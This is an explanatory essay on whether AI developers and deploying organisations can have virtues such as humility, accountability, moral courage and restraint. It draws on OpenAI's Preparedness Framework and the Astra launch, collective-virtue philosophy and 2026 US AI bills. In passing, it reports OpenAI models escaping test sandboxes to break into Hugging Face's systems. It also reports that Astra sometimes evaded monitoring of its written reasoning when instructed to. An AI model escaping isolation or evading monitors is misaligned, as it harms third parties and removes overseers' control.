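# Humility, accountability, moral courage and restraint in organisations that develop and deploy AI

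## What a deployment decision is and where virtues come in

Deploying an artificial intelligence (AI) system means putting it to use, for example by opening it to the public, giving it access to a company's files, or installing it on a hospital ward. Someone has to decide whether to deploy the system, who can use it, for what purposes, and when to withdraw it. Companies that train AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, face these decisions with every model, and hospitals, police forces, banks and schools face them when they buy those companies' products.

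Laws and company policies govern part of a deployment decision. They leave much to judgement, and people who dislike how an organisation used its judgement often criticise its character, calling a company arrogant or a public authority spineless. Humility, accountability, moral courage and restraint are words that praise character, and philosophers call traits of this kind virtues. They disagree about whether an organisation itself can have virtues or only the people who work in it can.

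A *developer* is an organisation that trains an AI model. A *deploying organisation* uses an AI system in its own work or offers it to others, whether or not it trained the model. A hospital that buys a program for reading X-rays is a deploying organisation. OpenAI is both, since it trains models, sells access to them and uses them in its own offices. The industry sometimes uses a narrower definition. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* uses "deployers" to mean organisations that serve models or AI-based applications to end users. Under that definition, a police force that only uses a purchased tool to search faces would probably count as a user, though it still has to make a deployment decision.

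### From training to withdrawal

A public launch comes late in a chain of decisions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026).

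A model can affect outsiders even during research, while staff train and test it in isolated computing environments known as sandboxes, so developers may already have decisions to make. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, the models got round the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face, as OpenAI later stressed. In September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the kind of training in which a model tries things and receives a grade. If that is right, continuing to train a model is already a decision that someone should have to justify.

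Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. At OpenAI, this is when the model leaves the sandbox and employees start doing real work with it. 日本時事新聞 reported that OpenAI describes this step as a large change in risk because the model can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Some models are only deployed internally. The one that did most of the damage in July was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release.

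Developers usually release a model to outside users in parts. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it first gave access to a limited set of organisations in a programme called Daybreak. Paying ChatGPT customers and outside software developers were to follow "in the coming days", as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI limited the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. A developer can therefore release some abilities and withhold others, or give some customers more access than others, and debates about whether a model "should have been released" are often about which abilities to release and to whom.

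Withdrawal comes last, and may mean a pause, a restriction or permanent retirement. How hard it is depends on who holds the model. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI has built a central control for research work on its own machines that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of the order. A developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that define it, cannot call back the copies. A hospital is in between. It can switch a tool off, but if it has cut the staff who used to do the job, doing so will be far harder than not buying the tool would have been.

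Who makes these decisions varies widely between deploying organisations. In a hospital, typically, a clinical department asks for the tool, staff responsible for purchasing, security and data protection examine it, a safety or governance committee gives an opinion, and a senior executive signs. The doctor then decides, patient by patient, whether to act on the tool's output. In a police force, the chief officer usually has the main say, but elected politicians may have one too. Some American cities, for example, require a council vote before the police acquire surveillance technology. Neither the hospital nor the police force helped train the model, and both depend heavily on the supplier's account of what it can do. The supplier, in turn, knows little about the conditions in which they will use it. No one person sees the whole decision, so everyone involved can easily believe that somebody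 else made it.

### Safety frameworks and system cards

Developers have published policies, called *safety frameworks*, on how they intend to make the most dangerous of these decisions. These policies link dangerous capabilities to the safeguards the developer will require. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, compares such policies. Their shared features include conditions for halting development, a timetable for tests, and some form of oversight.

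OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), first issued in December 2023, shows how such a policy works. It covers three areas of capability: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. It addresses risks of "severe harm", meaning events that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI sets two thresholds in each area.

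A model reaches *High* when it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm. In cybersecurity, that could mean automating attacks from start to finish against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing such a model. A model reaches *Critical* when it poses a meaningful risk of an unprecedented kind of threat. It would qualify if, with no human help, it could find and exploit flaws unknown to the software's makers in many well-protected critical systems. OpenAI then needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release, and is supposed to halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be good enough.

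Staff test the model and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. An internal panel of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, judges whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for deeper study. A Safeguards Report then describes the ways severe harm could occur, how well the protections work and what risk remains. The group can recommend deployment, request more evidence or propose stronger protections, but the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final choice and may accept the remaining risk. That same leadership appoints the group's members and can act without waiting for them. The board can reverse the leadership's decisions, and its Safety and Security Committee can review them and demand information.

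OpenAI applied this procedure to Astra. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra and was pausing any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security controls. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had delayed parts of development and release, and that it now considered the safeguards sufficient. It launched the model two days later.

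Developers accompany a launch of this kind with a *system card*, a report on the model's capabilities, tests and risks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which summarises Astra's card, reports how well the model resisted attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help. In a simulation built from more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. The card also reports unfavourable results. Astra was better than the earlier model at controlling its written reasoning, which OpenAI monitors for signs of trouble, and it sometimes evaded this monitoring when testers told it to. Readers can learn a lot from a system card, but the developer chose the tests, ran most of them and wrote up the results, and under the Preparedness Framework OpenAI may redact or summarise what it publishes.

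OpenAI wrote a version of this paperwork, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It sets a much lower threshold for disaster, counting risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

Even so, OpenAI's framework leaves much to judgment. OpenAI has promised to "sufficiently minimize" severe risks but has put no number on what is sufficient. Whether a model has crossed a threshold depends on test scores and also on "holistic judgment". An advisory group keen to ship could find the evidence good enough, while a more anxious one could keep asking for more tests, and both would have followed the procedure. Many harms also fall far short of the thousands of deaths that would count as severe, such as when a diagnostic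 tool misses tumours in one group of patients or a face search leads to the arrest of the wrong man. The organisation that bought the tool may have no framework at all. Virtues, if organisations can have them, would matter mostly where written rules don't settle a decision and someone has to use discretion, though better rules might serve instead.

### What a virtue is

Most later writers on virtue start from Aristotle's account in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, written in the fourth century BC. Aristotle holds that a virtue is a stable disposition, so one generous gift does not make a person generous, and one delayed launch does not make a company careful. The person must also act for the right reasons. A developer that postpones a release because its data centre is not ready may make the public safer, but it has shown no concern for safety.

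Aristotle also held that a virtue of character lies at a mean between two failings, one of too little and one of too much. A courageous person stands between the coward, who gives way to fear, and the reckless person, who fears less than the danger warrants. The mean is whatever the situation calls for, though people often misread it as advice to be moderate. Sometimes the right response is drastic, such as shutting the system down the same afternoon, and sometimes it is to go ahead. A hospital is too cautious if it leaves a well-tested tool unused for two years while patients come to harm that the tool would have prevented.

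| Virtue | What it is | Too little | Too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic humility | Recognising the limits of one's knowledge and letting them change what one does | Overconfidence | Paralysing doubt |
| Accountability | Readiness to explain a decision to someone who can question it, judge it and impose consequences | Evasion | Defensive box-ticking, with no one willing to decide |
| Moral courage | Doing what one judges right despite a serious cost or threat to oneself | Cowardice | Recklessness |
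| Restraint | A settled readiness not to use a power or a tool merely because one has it | Overreach | Refusing a tool that would do good |

These four virtues follow Aristotle's pattern more than his list. He discussed courage, but mainly that of a soldier facing death. Restraint resembles his temperance, which concerned bodily pleasures. He did not count humility as a virtue, and he thought it a fault to claim less than one deserves. Accountability fits least easily because it is partly an arrangement between two parties, and a company cannot be accountable if no one has the power to question it. But a company's character can include the willingness to submit to such questioning and answer honestly.

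Knowing the names of the failings does not tell anyone where the mean lies in a particular case. To find it, Aristotle relied on *practical wisdom* (*phronesis*), the trained ability to see what a situation requires and to act on it. This ability comes with experience, and he did not think anyone could reduce it to a formula. A member of an advisory group exercises it by noticing that a reassuring test result came from conditions nothing like real use, and saying so before the vote.

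### Three questions about one decision

Discussions of virtue quickly go wrong when people confuse three questions about a decision: whether it was right, whether the organisation made it for good reasons, and whether the organisation would do the same again under pressure.

Suppose a hospital switches off a program that ranks emergency patients by urgency, after nurses report several dangerous mistakes. Whether that was right depends on how patients do without the program, and they may do worse, since tired humans make mistakes too. The hospital's reasons are a separate matter. Its managers may have been worried about patients, or its insurer may have threatened to raise the premium. Even managers who were worried about patients may have acted in a quiet month, when going back to the old method was easy. The same managers might leave the program running in January, when the hospital is crowded.

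The same goes for Astra. OpenAI gave safety as its reason for slowing down, and in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) it described a two-week pause in some of its training and wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". The pause may have been right. But the company's models had just broken into another firm's computers, which would give any company legal and commercial motives for caution as well as moral ones, and an outsider cannot easily separate them. The pause is evidence that OpenAI will accept a two-week delay under pressure, but much weaker evidence that it would accept a six-month delay with a rival's model already on sale.

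## Whether an organisation can have virtues

People readily call a jury fair-minded or a fire brigade brave, but philosophers disagree about what makes such a statement true. Some think it describes only the people in the group, while others think the group itself can have the trait even when most of its members lack it. The disagreement matters in practice for an AI company. If a company's recklessness is just the recklessness of its staff, then calling it reckless insults many of its engineers, and hiring more careful people should fix the problem. If the company itself can be reckless, the criticism need not apply to those engineers, and hiring more careful people may not be enough.

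An invented case shows how the positions differ. An AI company has a nine-member release board that must approve each model before launch. The latest model would help an amateur break into hospital networks, and its safeguards fail too often. A rival has just launched something similar. Seven of the nine members privately want to launch the model because they own shares and are tired of coming second. The board still rejects it. The board may have shown a virtue, or the company may have, or only the two members who wanted to wait.

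### Adding up the members

On the *summative account*, a group has a trait only if enough of its members have it as individuals. By that test, the board is not careful about public safety, because only two of its members are. An advantage of the account is that it does not require a group mind separate from the members, and sometimes it is plainly right. *Can There Be Institutional Virtues?* (Fricker, 2009) gives the example of people who choose Swedish cars. Saying that these people care about safety just means that enough of them do.

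A group can lack a virtue that all its members have. The philosopher Reza Lahroodi imagined a church committee whose members are each open-minded about gay rights but become closed-minded when they meet, perhaps because each wants the others to think he follows the church's line, or because they fear powerful people outside the committee. De Ridder's *Three models for collective intellectual virtues* (2022) describes more ordinary ways for this to happen. Open-minded people may encourage one another until the group will believe anything. A creative person and a meticulous one may undermine each other's strengths, and a conservative organisation can reject every sound idea its bolder employees propose.

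Fricker does not think that Lahroodi's committee settles the matter, because a defender of the summative account can reply that each member really is closed-minded during the meeting, if out of character, and that the committee's closed-mindedness is the sum of theirs. She relies instead on the committee of an amateur dramatics society. Its members live nearby, and as residents they are fed up with the society, which takes all the parking places on a Thursday evening. They would not be sorry if it folded. As committee members, though, they are committed to its survival and work for it wholeheartedly. Fricker borrows a term from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard and says that a person has several *practical identities*, such as parent, professional or committee member, each with its own commitments. The members are devoted to the society only in the identity that already involves the group,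 so the committee's devotion cannot be a sum of attitudes they hold apart from it. The seven board members who want to ship could be in the same position, with one view as shareholders and another as members of the board.

She also had an actual case in mind. In 1999 a report by Sir William Macpherson on the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a black teenager, found London's Metropolitan Police institutionally racist. The force's commissioner had feared that officers and the public would take this to mean that most officers went about their work with racism in their minds. Macpherson meant a collective failure to serve people properly because of their colour, culture or ethnic origin, which could show in the force's processes as well as in unwitting prejudice. Anyone who thinks about groups only summatively will hear an accusation against thousands of officers and try to rebut it by pointing to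 the decent ones. An AI company accused of recklessness would make the same mistake if it replied by pointing to its careful employees.

### Joint commitment

A group can have a feature that its members lack without deserving any credit for it. Fricker imagines a jury of thoroughly prejudiced people who reach a fair verdict because their prejudices happen to cancel out. She denies that this jury has the virtue of fair-mindedness, because virtuous conduct has to come from a good motive or skill, and none of the jurors was responding to what fairness required. Three members of the release board might likewise vote against a release because they dislike the head of product, three because they are building a competing model, and three because they are afraid of being sued. The public would be safer, but only by luck, and the board might have approved a different model.

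To rule out luck, Fricker turns to an idea from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert. A *joint commitment* is one that people make together, as a body, so that each may call the others to account for breaking it. Two people who agree to go for a walk have made one, and if one of them suddenly jumps on a passing bus, he owes the other an explanation. On Fricker's account, a group acquires a virtue as follows:

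1. The members make clear to one another that they are ready to pursue a good end together, such as keeping dangerous models off the market, and everyone knows that everyone has done so.
2. They commit to that end because it is good, and not, say, because it will please a regulator.
3. The group reliably achieves the end, over a suitable stretch of time and in varied circumstances.

For virtues that are more like skills, Fricker drops the requirement about reasons. Four soldiers on night watch who each face a different direction, as the army trained them to, are a vigilant team whatever their motives. Care for the public seems to require the right motive as well as the right conduct.

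None of this requires the members to care in private. Some may lead, while others, whom Fricker calls *passengers*, go along with the commitment in their role as members. She even allows that a committee made up entirely of passengers can be virtuous, if they serve in an institution with effective procedures and follow them in the right spirit. She calls someone who does not go along a *stowaway*. If one member of the release board refused to accept the commitment, the virtue would, strictly speaking, belong only to the other eight. By the same rule, an employee who refuses to join in a vicious practice is not part of the group that deserves the blame.

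The release board can be virtuous on this account even though most of its members want to ship. This is because the two careful members lead, the other seven accept that the board is there to protect people, and the board turns down unsafe models repeatedly, as the account requires, rather than just once.

Critics have found this account both too easy to satisfy and too demanding. De Rooij (2022), in *Group Character*, argues that it is too easy, using an invented company called Honest Tobacco. Its executives have spent decades discrediting research on the dangers of smoking. When profits fall, a public relations firm suggests a change of image but warns that a show of honesty for money's sake will probably backfire. The executives therefore jointly commit the company to honesty for its own sake, although each agrees only because honesty is good for business. If the company is efficient at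 whatever it commits to, it seems to become honest as soon as they make the commitment. De Rooij objects that a virtue takes time and practice to acquire, and that the executives can jointly drop the commitment once lying becomes profitable. Fricker would reply that a company which dropped its values so easily was never reliable. That is a fair reply, but it implies that something other than the joint commitment has to make the company reliable.

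Byerly and Byerly (2016), in *Collective Virtue*, reject both parts of the account, commitment and reliability. They argue that a group can commit to a kind of behaviour without being disposed to it. They also think that reliability should not be part of the definition. People often say that a research team avoids mistakes because it is cautious, but if being cautious partly consists in reliably avoiding mistakes, this explains nothing. On their own view, a group has a virtue to the extent that its members are disposed, as members, to behave in the ways typical of it. A new release board that has never seen a dangerous model could therefore already be careful, though outsiders would have little to judge it by. This view also lets a group have a virtue to some degree, which seems right, since few organisations are wholly brave or wholly cowardly.

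Konzelmann Ziv (2012), in *Institutional virtue*, sets a much higher standard. People achieve something by doing their duty because they were not made for that purpose, whereas an institution is created to perform certain duties. A court that neutralises prejudice is therefore only doing its job, and shows no special virtue by that alone. Konzelmann Ziv thinks that institutional virtue would have to show in action beyond duty, such as the bravery of the fire brigade at the Fukushima nuclear plant despite radioactive contamination. Joint commitment is a poor model for such bravery because it gives members the right to rebuke anyone who fails to comply, and nobody deserves blame for not going beyond their duty. She also finds it implausible that a brigade could be brave if its members were cowards who acted bravely only in their role, so some of the firefighters must themselves have been willing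 to go.

Konzelmann Ziv therefore wants a group's virtue to grow out of its members' own attitudes, and takes her model from Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner's work on consensus in the 1970s. In that model, each person weights the others' opinions by how much they respect the others' judgement, moves to the weighted average, and repeats this until the group agrees. Suppose one director would give up 80 per cent of a product's profit to make it safer than the law requires, and another would give up 20 per cent. The first puts three-quarters of the weight on her own view and a quarter on her colleague's, while he weights the two views equally. After one round they stand at 65 and 50 per cent, after two at about 61 and 58, and they settle at 60. The result belongs to the group, but both directors have come to share it. The seven people on the release board still privately want to ship, so they have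 not converged in this way, and Konzelmann Ziv would probably give the board no credit.

Her argument works better for courts, which are set up to be fair, than for AI companies, which investors set up to sell AI. A release board that does its duty by blocking a release acts against the investors' interest, and doing so year after year looks like an achievement. Safety duties are also often vague, as OpenAI's are, and a company that interprets one strictly when a looser interpretation would make more money is already doing more than anyone can force it to do.

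### Imitation without a group mind

In *A Theory of Collective Virtue*, Baddorf and McKay (2024) set out a view they call *imitationism*, which does not require joint commitment. On this view, an organisation has a virtue if it has a reasonably broad and stable disposition that resembles the human virtue closely enough in function and content. To match in function, the disposition must do for the organisation what the virtue does for a person. Courage, for example, helps a person work out what to do in danger and then do it. To match in content, the disposition must be about the same things as the human virtue. Courage involves an attitude towards danger, and compassion involves concern for other people's welfare.

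The second requirement doesn't imply a group mind, because many things without minds have content. A written sentence is about something, and so is the Catholic Church's opposition to birth control, which explains much of what the Church does, whatever individual priests believe. Baddorf and McKay doubt that organisations literally have beliefs or desires, but they think that official positions and settled ways of deciding are similar enough to meet the requirement.

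Baddorf and McKay adapt a case from the philosopher Kendy Hess to show how far an organisation's character can differ from that of its staff. Everyone at a company called ACME cares about the environment. The company decides to make steel additives, and different employees revise the plan to trim the cost, change how workers handle the materials, improve efficiency, reduce workers' exposure and substitute chemicals that are easier to buy. Each change is sensible, but the finished production line pollutes a river. ACME's decision-making process took no account of the river, so the company is careless about the environment, although nobody who works there is. Baddorf and McKay then reverse the case. The staff don't care about the environment, but they carefully follow a company policy of checking for damage and repairing it. This company has a virtue, although its employees never jointly committed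 themselves to caring about rivers.

The release board closely resembles the reversed case. Imitationists would ask whether the company would also reject a model that was dangerous in some other way, or reject one next year with a larger contract at stake. They would also ask what its decisions respond to, but would not need to know what the nine members promised one another. If the company's policy directs the board to consider harm to outsiders, and the board does so, the wishes of the seven do not prevent the company from having care for the public as a trait. If the policy is about legal exposure, the company has a different trait, which will lead to different decisions than care for the public would whenever a harm is unlikely to reach a court.

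Baddorf and McKay are also more generous to the prejudiced jury. They agree that there is no virtue in a lucky mixture of prejudices. But if a legal system regularly picks jurors whose biases will balance, the fairness is no accident, and they are inclined to call it a virtue, though perhaps of the legal system and not of the jury. They would say so whether or not anyone designed the system with this in mind, and here they seem to go too far. A method chosen because it is fair reflects a concern for fairness, but if nobody chose it for that reason, the system just reliably produces balanced juries, and it is hard to see why that deserves praise.

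### Whether structures and members are enough

The philosopher Sean Cordell thinks that people can describe all of this without ascribing virtues to organisations. Baddorf and McKay present his objection as a dilemma. Virtue in the full sense seems to require the ability to reflect on what is valuable and to act on it. If organisations need this ability to count as virtuous, they can hardly have it without a group mind. If they don't need it, their supposed virtues are too unlike human ones to be called virtues. Cordell would speak instead of desirable structures, and of the virtues that people show in their roles as members. On his view, we can say that the AI company has a good procedure and that nine people followed it under temptation, without adding that the board was brave. He can also easily account for the dramatics committee, because its members' devotion to the society, though not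 private, is still the devotion of those particular people while they do the committee's work.

Baddorf and McKay reply to both sides of the dilemma. Virtue may be a matter of degree, ranging from a knife's sharpness to human virtue, and organisations could be close enough to the human end to count as having virtues. Or an organisation may be able to reflect through people who do so on its behalf. A company might, for instance, pay someone to ask every year whether its release policy still protects anybody.

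They also think that structure alone cannot explain how people respond to organisations. People admire a government for its justice and disdain a charity that keeps drifting from its mission. An employee who learns that she has been working for a vicious organisation may feel a horror that she would not feel if she learned that its reporting lines were inefficient. People who want to reform an organisation do well to start with the trait they want, because many different combinations of rules and staff could produce it.

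These reasons show that it is useful to speak of an organisation's virtues, but a sceptic could accept them all and still regard such talk as a convenient fiction. Neither side thinks that the private characters of the staff settle the question, and both hold that structures work together with what people do in their roles. They disagree about whether the organisation deserves praise or blame in its own right, and on this the ACME example seems to favour Baddorf and McKay. Cordell can say that ACME lacked a rule about rivers, but people blame the company for lacking it, even if no particular employee should have written it. It therefore makes sense to speak of an *organisational virtue*, one that belongs to the organisation itself and rests on its shared commitments, procedures and habits of decision. Attributing a virtue to the organisation does not remove the need to find out what individuals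 did.

### Building the commitment in

If a commitment alone is too flimsy, an organisation needs something to make it last. Kaeslin (2024), in *Virtuous Collective Attention*, points out that Fricker requires a virtuous group to be reliable but does not explain how it becomes reliable. Her own explanation starts from Aristotle's distinction between virtue and self-control. A self-controlled person resists the cake she wants, whereas a virtuous person, on the usual reading of Aristotle, has trained her inclinations to agree with her judgement, which makes her good conduct steadier. An organisation has no appetites to train, but Kaeslin argues that policies, rules and procedures play the same role in an organisation as trained inclinations do in a person, so a group can be fully virtuous only if it has built its commitment into them.

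Kaeslin would look for a company's inclination towards safety in its roles, because for her a group consists of roles, which different people can fill, and not of the individuals who fill them. The release board may therefore show more than mere self-control, even if it looks like seven people straining to be good. Suppose that the rules block a launch whenever the safeguards fail a test, and that a board member's job includes defending that rule. Then the company is inclined towards safety, whatever its directors privately want. If there are no such rules, and everything depends on each member following their conscience at every meeting, the company may have a good record but it lacks that inclination.

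Kaeslin's claim risks becoming true by definition. She considers a group of friends who have cleaned their neighbourhood's streets every week for twenty years with no written rules, and answers that friendship can itself be how they have institutionalised their commitment. If friendship counts, it is hard to think of a lasting practice that wouldn't. The more useful point is that the commitment must not depend on how particular people feel on the day.

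Rules alone do not give an organisation virtues. Fricker compares an institution's structure to a skeleton, which has no virtues until people put flesh on it by acting. Enron, the American energy trader that collapsed after a huge fraud, had thorough ethics codes and an extensive corporate citizenship programme. According to de Rooij, who draws on a study by Ronald Sims and Johannes Brinkmann, its employees gradually began breaking norms until fraud was part of the routine. De Rooij thinks such routines are like a person's habits. They take time to form, and they change as people learn from the results, for better or worse. Routines therefore also help to explain why an organisation can deserve credit for its character, and why Honest Tobacco does not on its first day.

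OpenAI's Preparedness Framework only partly builds a commitment to safety into the company. The chief executive has the final say on releases, so much of any inclination towards safety that the framework gives the company still depends on him and on the board's willingness to overrule him.

### Character or circumstances

All these accounts assume that stable character exists, which some philosophers and psychologists, known as *situationists*, doubt even of individuals. They hold that conduct depends far more on circumstances, often trivial ones, than on character. De Rooij reviews their evidence. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, a majority of people were willing to do what they believed was serious harm to a stranger because an authority figure told them to. John Darley and Daniel Batson sent seminary students across a campus to give a talk on the Good Samaritan, the parable about stopping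 to help a stranger, and arranged for them to pass a man slumped in distress. Most of the students with time to spare helped him, but most of those in a hurry did not. Their religious background and moral beliefs made no clear difference. The philosopher Gilbert Harman concludes that ethics should give up on virtue. John Doris leaves room for *local* traits, which produce consistent behaviour only in a narrow range of situations.

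Some defenders of virtue reply that it was always supposed to be rare, so it proves little if most people fail. Miguel Alzola objects that many of the experiments observed each person only once, which is not enough to measure consistency. Baddorf and McKay argue more modestly that if people can have virtues even though their dispositions are patchier than they seem, organisations should not have to meet a higher standard.

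It is unclear whether organisations behave more or less consistently than individuals. Groups create their own pressures. A person is less likely to help a stranger when there are more onlookers, and each of nine board members may likewise wait for somebody else to object. But the philosopher Peter French thought that corporations would probably behave more consistently than people because of how they are set up, and Per Sandin has also argued that institutions are relatively stable. De Rooij points out that organisations lack the psychological weaknesses of individuals but are open to other influences. French's prediction is mostly untested because, as De Rooij also notes, researchers have yet to study which of these influences make an organisation's conduct vary.

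The seminary students' behaviour suggests looking for an organisation's virtues in how it arranges its circumstances. An AI company with a rival's product already on sale is in a hurry nearly all the time, and its values statement may predict its conduct about as poorly as the students' beliefs predicted theirs. But an organisation can control many of its own circumstances. It can forbid a release vote in the week after a competitor's launch, or fill the board with people whose pay does not depend on the launch date. Individuals can do this too, but few can bind themselves so formally. A company that takes such steps out of concern for the public shows that it knows it is susceptible to pressure and has acted on that knowledge, which is a fair part of what anyone could ask of its character.

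Situationism does undermine the habit of inferring a general character from one good decision. A developer might be scrupulous about models that can hack but careless about its users' privacy. Doris's concept of local traits describes such a company well, and anyone praising it should name the kind of decision that earned the praise.

### New leaders and new owners

Ordinary turnover does not much threaten the claim that an organisation can have virtues. Byerly and Byerly argue that a research team can lose or replace a member and stay as cautious as before. They take this as evidence that the caution belongs to the team. The team's caution explains why it did not overstate its findings better than a list of its current members does, since the team would have held back with somewhat different members too. On Kaeslin's view, this is what we should expect of a group made up of roles.

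A new chief executive is different, because the role includes the power to change the other roles. The problem de Rooij found in joint commitments also applies here, since whoever can make a commitment can usually undo it. He lists ways to make this harder. A company can write its values into its charter or by-laws, appoint an independent oversight board, or tie bonuses to upholding those values. In the Netherlands, a company's articles of association must state its objectives, and executives who act against them risk being sued. Changing such documents takes time and money, and usually requires the consent of people other than the executives.

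Much of this protects a company from its managers but does little to protect it from its owners. A buyer with enough votes may be able to amend the articles, replace the directors and dissolve the release board. If an outsider buys a careful company and removes its safeguards, it is natural to say that the company was careful and has stopped being so. Similarly, illness can destroy a person's patience, and we don't then conclude that she was always impatient.

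The case is different when the owner has been there all along, letting the release board decide when little money is at stake but ready to overrule it for a large enough contract. His readiness to do so is part of how the company makes decisions. On Baddorf and McKay's test, it counts against the company even in years when he does nothing, because a disposition includes what would happen in circumstances that have not yet arisen. The nine board members may have behaved well at every meeting, but the company is careful only when too little money is at stake for the owner to step in.

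## Why ask for virtues as well as rules and laws

A company whose owner will overrule its release board for a large enough contract seems to need a law more than it needs a better character. Outsiders can do little about the owner, but a legislature can forbid the release. Many critics of AI companies stop there and regard talk of virtue as a distraction. The argument for wanting virtues as well runs roughly as follows:

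1. Published principles do not settle particular cases.
2. Laws and detailed rules could settle them, but they lag behind new capabilities.
3. People under pressure find ways round rules they do not care about.
4. Good deployment therefore also requires organisations, and people in them, who are disposed to act well where the rules are silent, late or easy to dodge.

All three premises are open to dispute. The conclusion also does not establish which dispositions an organisation needs, or whether a company that answers to shareholders can have them.

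### Principles and particular cases

By 2019 at least 84 public and private initiatives had published ethical principles for AI. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) found that such documents were converging on five principles: transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. They also found wide disagreement about what the five mean, whom they bind and how to apply them. For example, two hospitals could both promise that their scan-reading program will be fair and still buy different programs. One might take fairness to mean that the program should miss the same share of tumours in every group of patients, and the other that it should miss as few tumours as possible overall.

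In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) argues that the apparent consensus hides disagreements of this kind. He thinks doctors get some use out of similar principles because medicine has four things that AI development lacks.

- **A common aim.** Doctors work for the patient's health and have a *fiduciary duty* to the patient, which means a duty to put the patient's interests first. AI developers have no equivalent of the patient, and the people who build, buy and are subject to a system often want different things.
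- **A professional history.** Doctors have argued for centuries about what a good doctor does, and have revised their standards after horrors such as the Nazi experiments on prisoners. The codes of the main computing associations are short and theoretical by comparison.
- **Ways of turning principles into practice.** Ethics committees, professional boards and precedents tell doctors what a principle requires in a given case.
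- **Sanctions.** A negligent doctor can lose her licence and face a malpractice claim. Most software engineers need no licence, so expulsion from a professional body does not stop them working.

The last of these gaps has narrowed since 2019 because California and the European Union now place legal duties on the largest developers, but the first has hardly changed.

Advocates of virtue ethics often cite Mittelstadt, but he does not draw their conclusion. He finds it unacceptable for people to have to rely on developers' personal convictions or fear of bad publicity to protect vital interests such as privacy. He wants independent audits, and licences for developers of high-risk systems. He also wants an ethics of AI businesses, because codes written for individual professionals focus attention on a few bad engineers instead of the business that employs them.

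His argument also creates a problem for virtues, since "be humble" is no more precise than "be fair". Defenders of principles can at least reply that a company could test itself against its own principles. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) proposes that internal auditors check a system against the company's declared principles before deployment, which forces somebody to define what would count as failure. As for virtues, hospital managers who care about fairness will ask for the error figures for each group, and will not settle on whichever definition of fairness favours the cheaper program. This is only a partial answer, because caring about fairness does not establish which definition is correct, and two equally conscientious boards could look at the same figures and decide differently. Virtues improve how people decide, but outsiders who want to know the decision in advance still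 need a rule.

### Laws and the pace of AI

Andrew Freedman, head of the AI governance group Fathom, put the second premise strongly in a statement that Capitol Releases carried, saying that AI "moves faster than any law can keep up with". Events in the US Congress in 2026 partly support his claim.

On 23 July, members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits and incident reports from developers, with heavier duties for larger ones (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Its core had gone from discussion draft to bill in seven weeks, which the blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* calls fast for Congress on any subject. The same day, two other representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability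 to slow, suspend or shut down those systems (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). But of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee that summer, none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

By early December Congress had three serious proposals before it, none of them law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ on how much they would take out of companies' hands:

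- The revised FRONTIER Act, from the Democratic representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards. Independent organisations would do the testing.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system, under which a developer needs approval before it releases an advanced model. It too relies on independent organisations for the tests.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal as well as external deployment. The Commerce Secretary could block a release, and developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow.

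Under MONITOR or SAFE AI, OpenAI's chief executive would no longer make the final decision on releasing the company's most advanced models. But most of SAFE AI would not take effect for 18 months, though emergency powers to halt a model would apply almost immediately. OpenAI launched Astra 27 days after announcing that the model might have reached its Critical threshold.

So rules do lag, though politics explains much of the delay. The executive branch can act faster than Congress. The White House's SI Force, for example, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Legislators can also leave a statute's details to a regulator, who updates them.

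A company's good reputation can help delay or weaken laws. Mittelstadt warned in 2019 that companies give policymakers a reason not to regulate when they commit to ethical codes. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, thinks this has happened before, when Congress left social media companies to regulate themselves.

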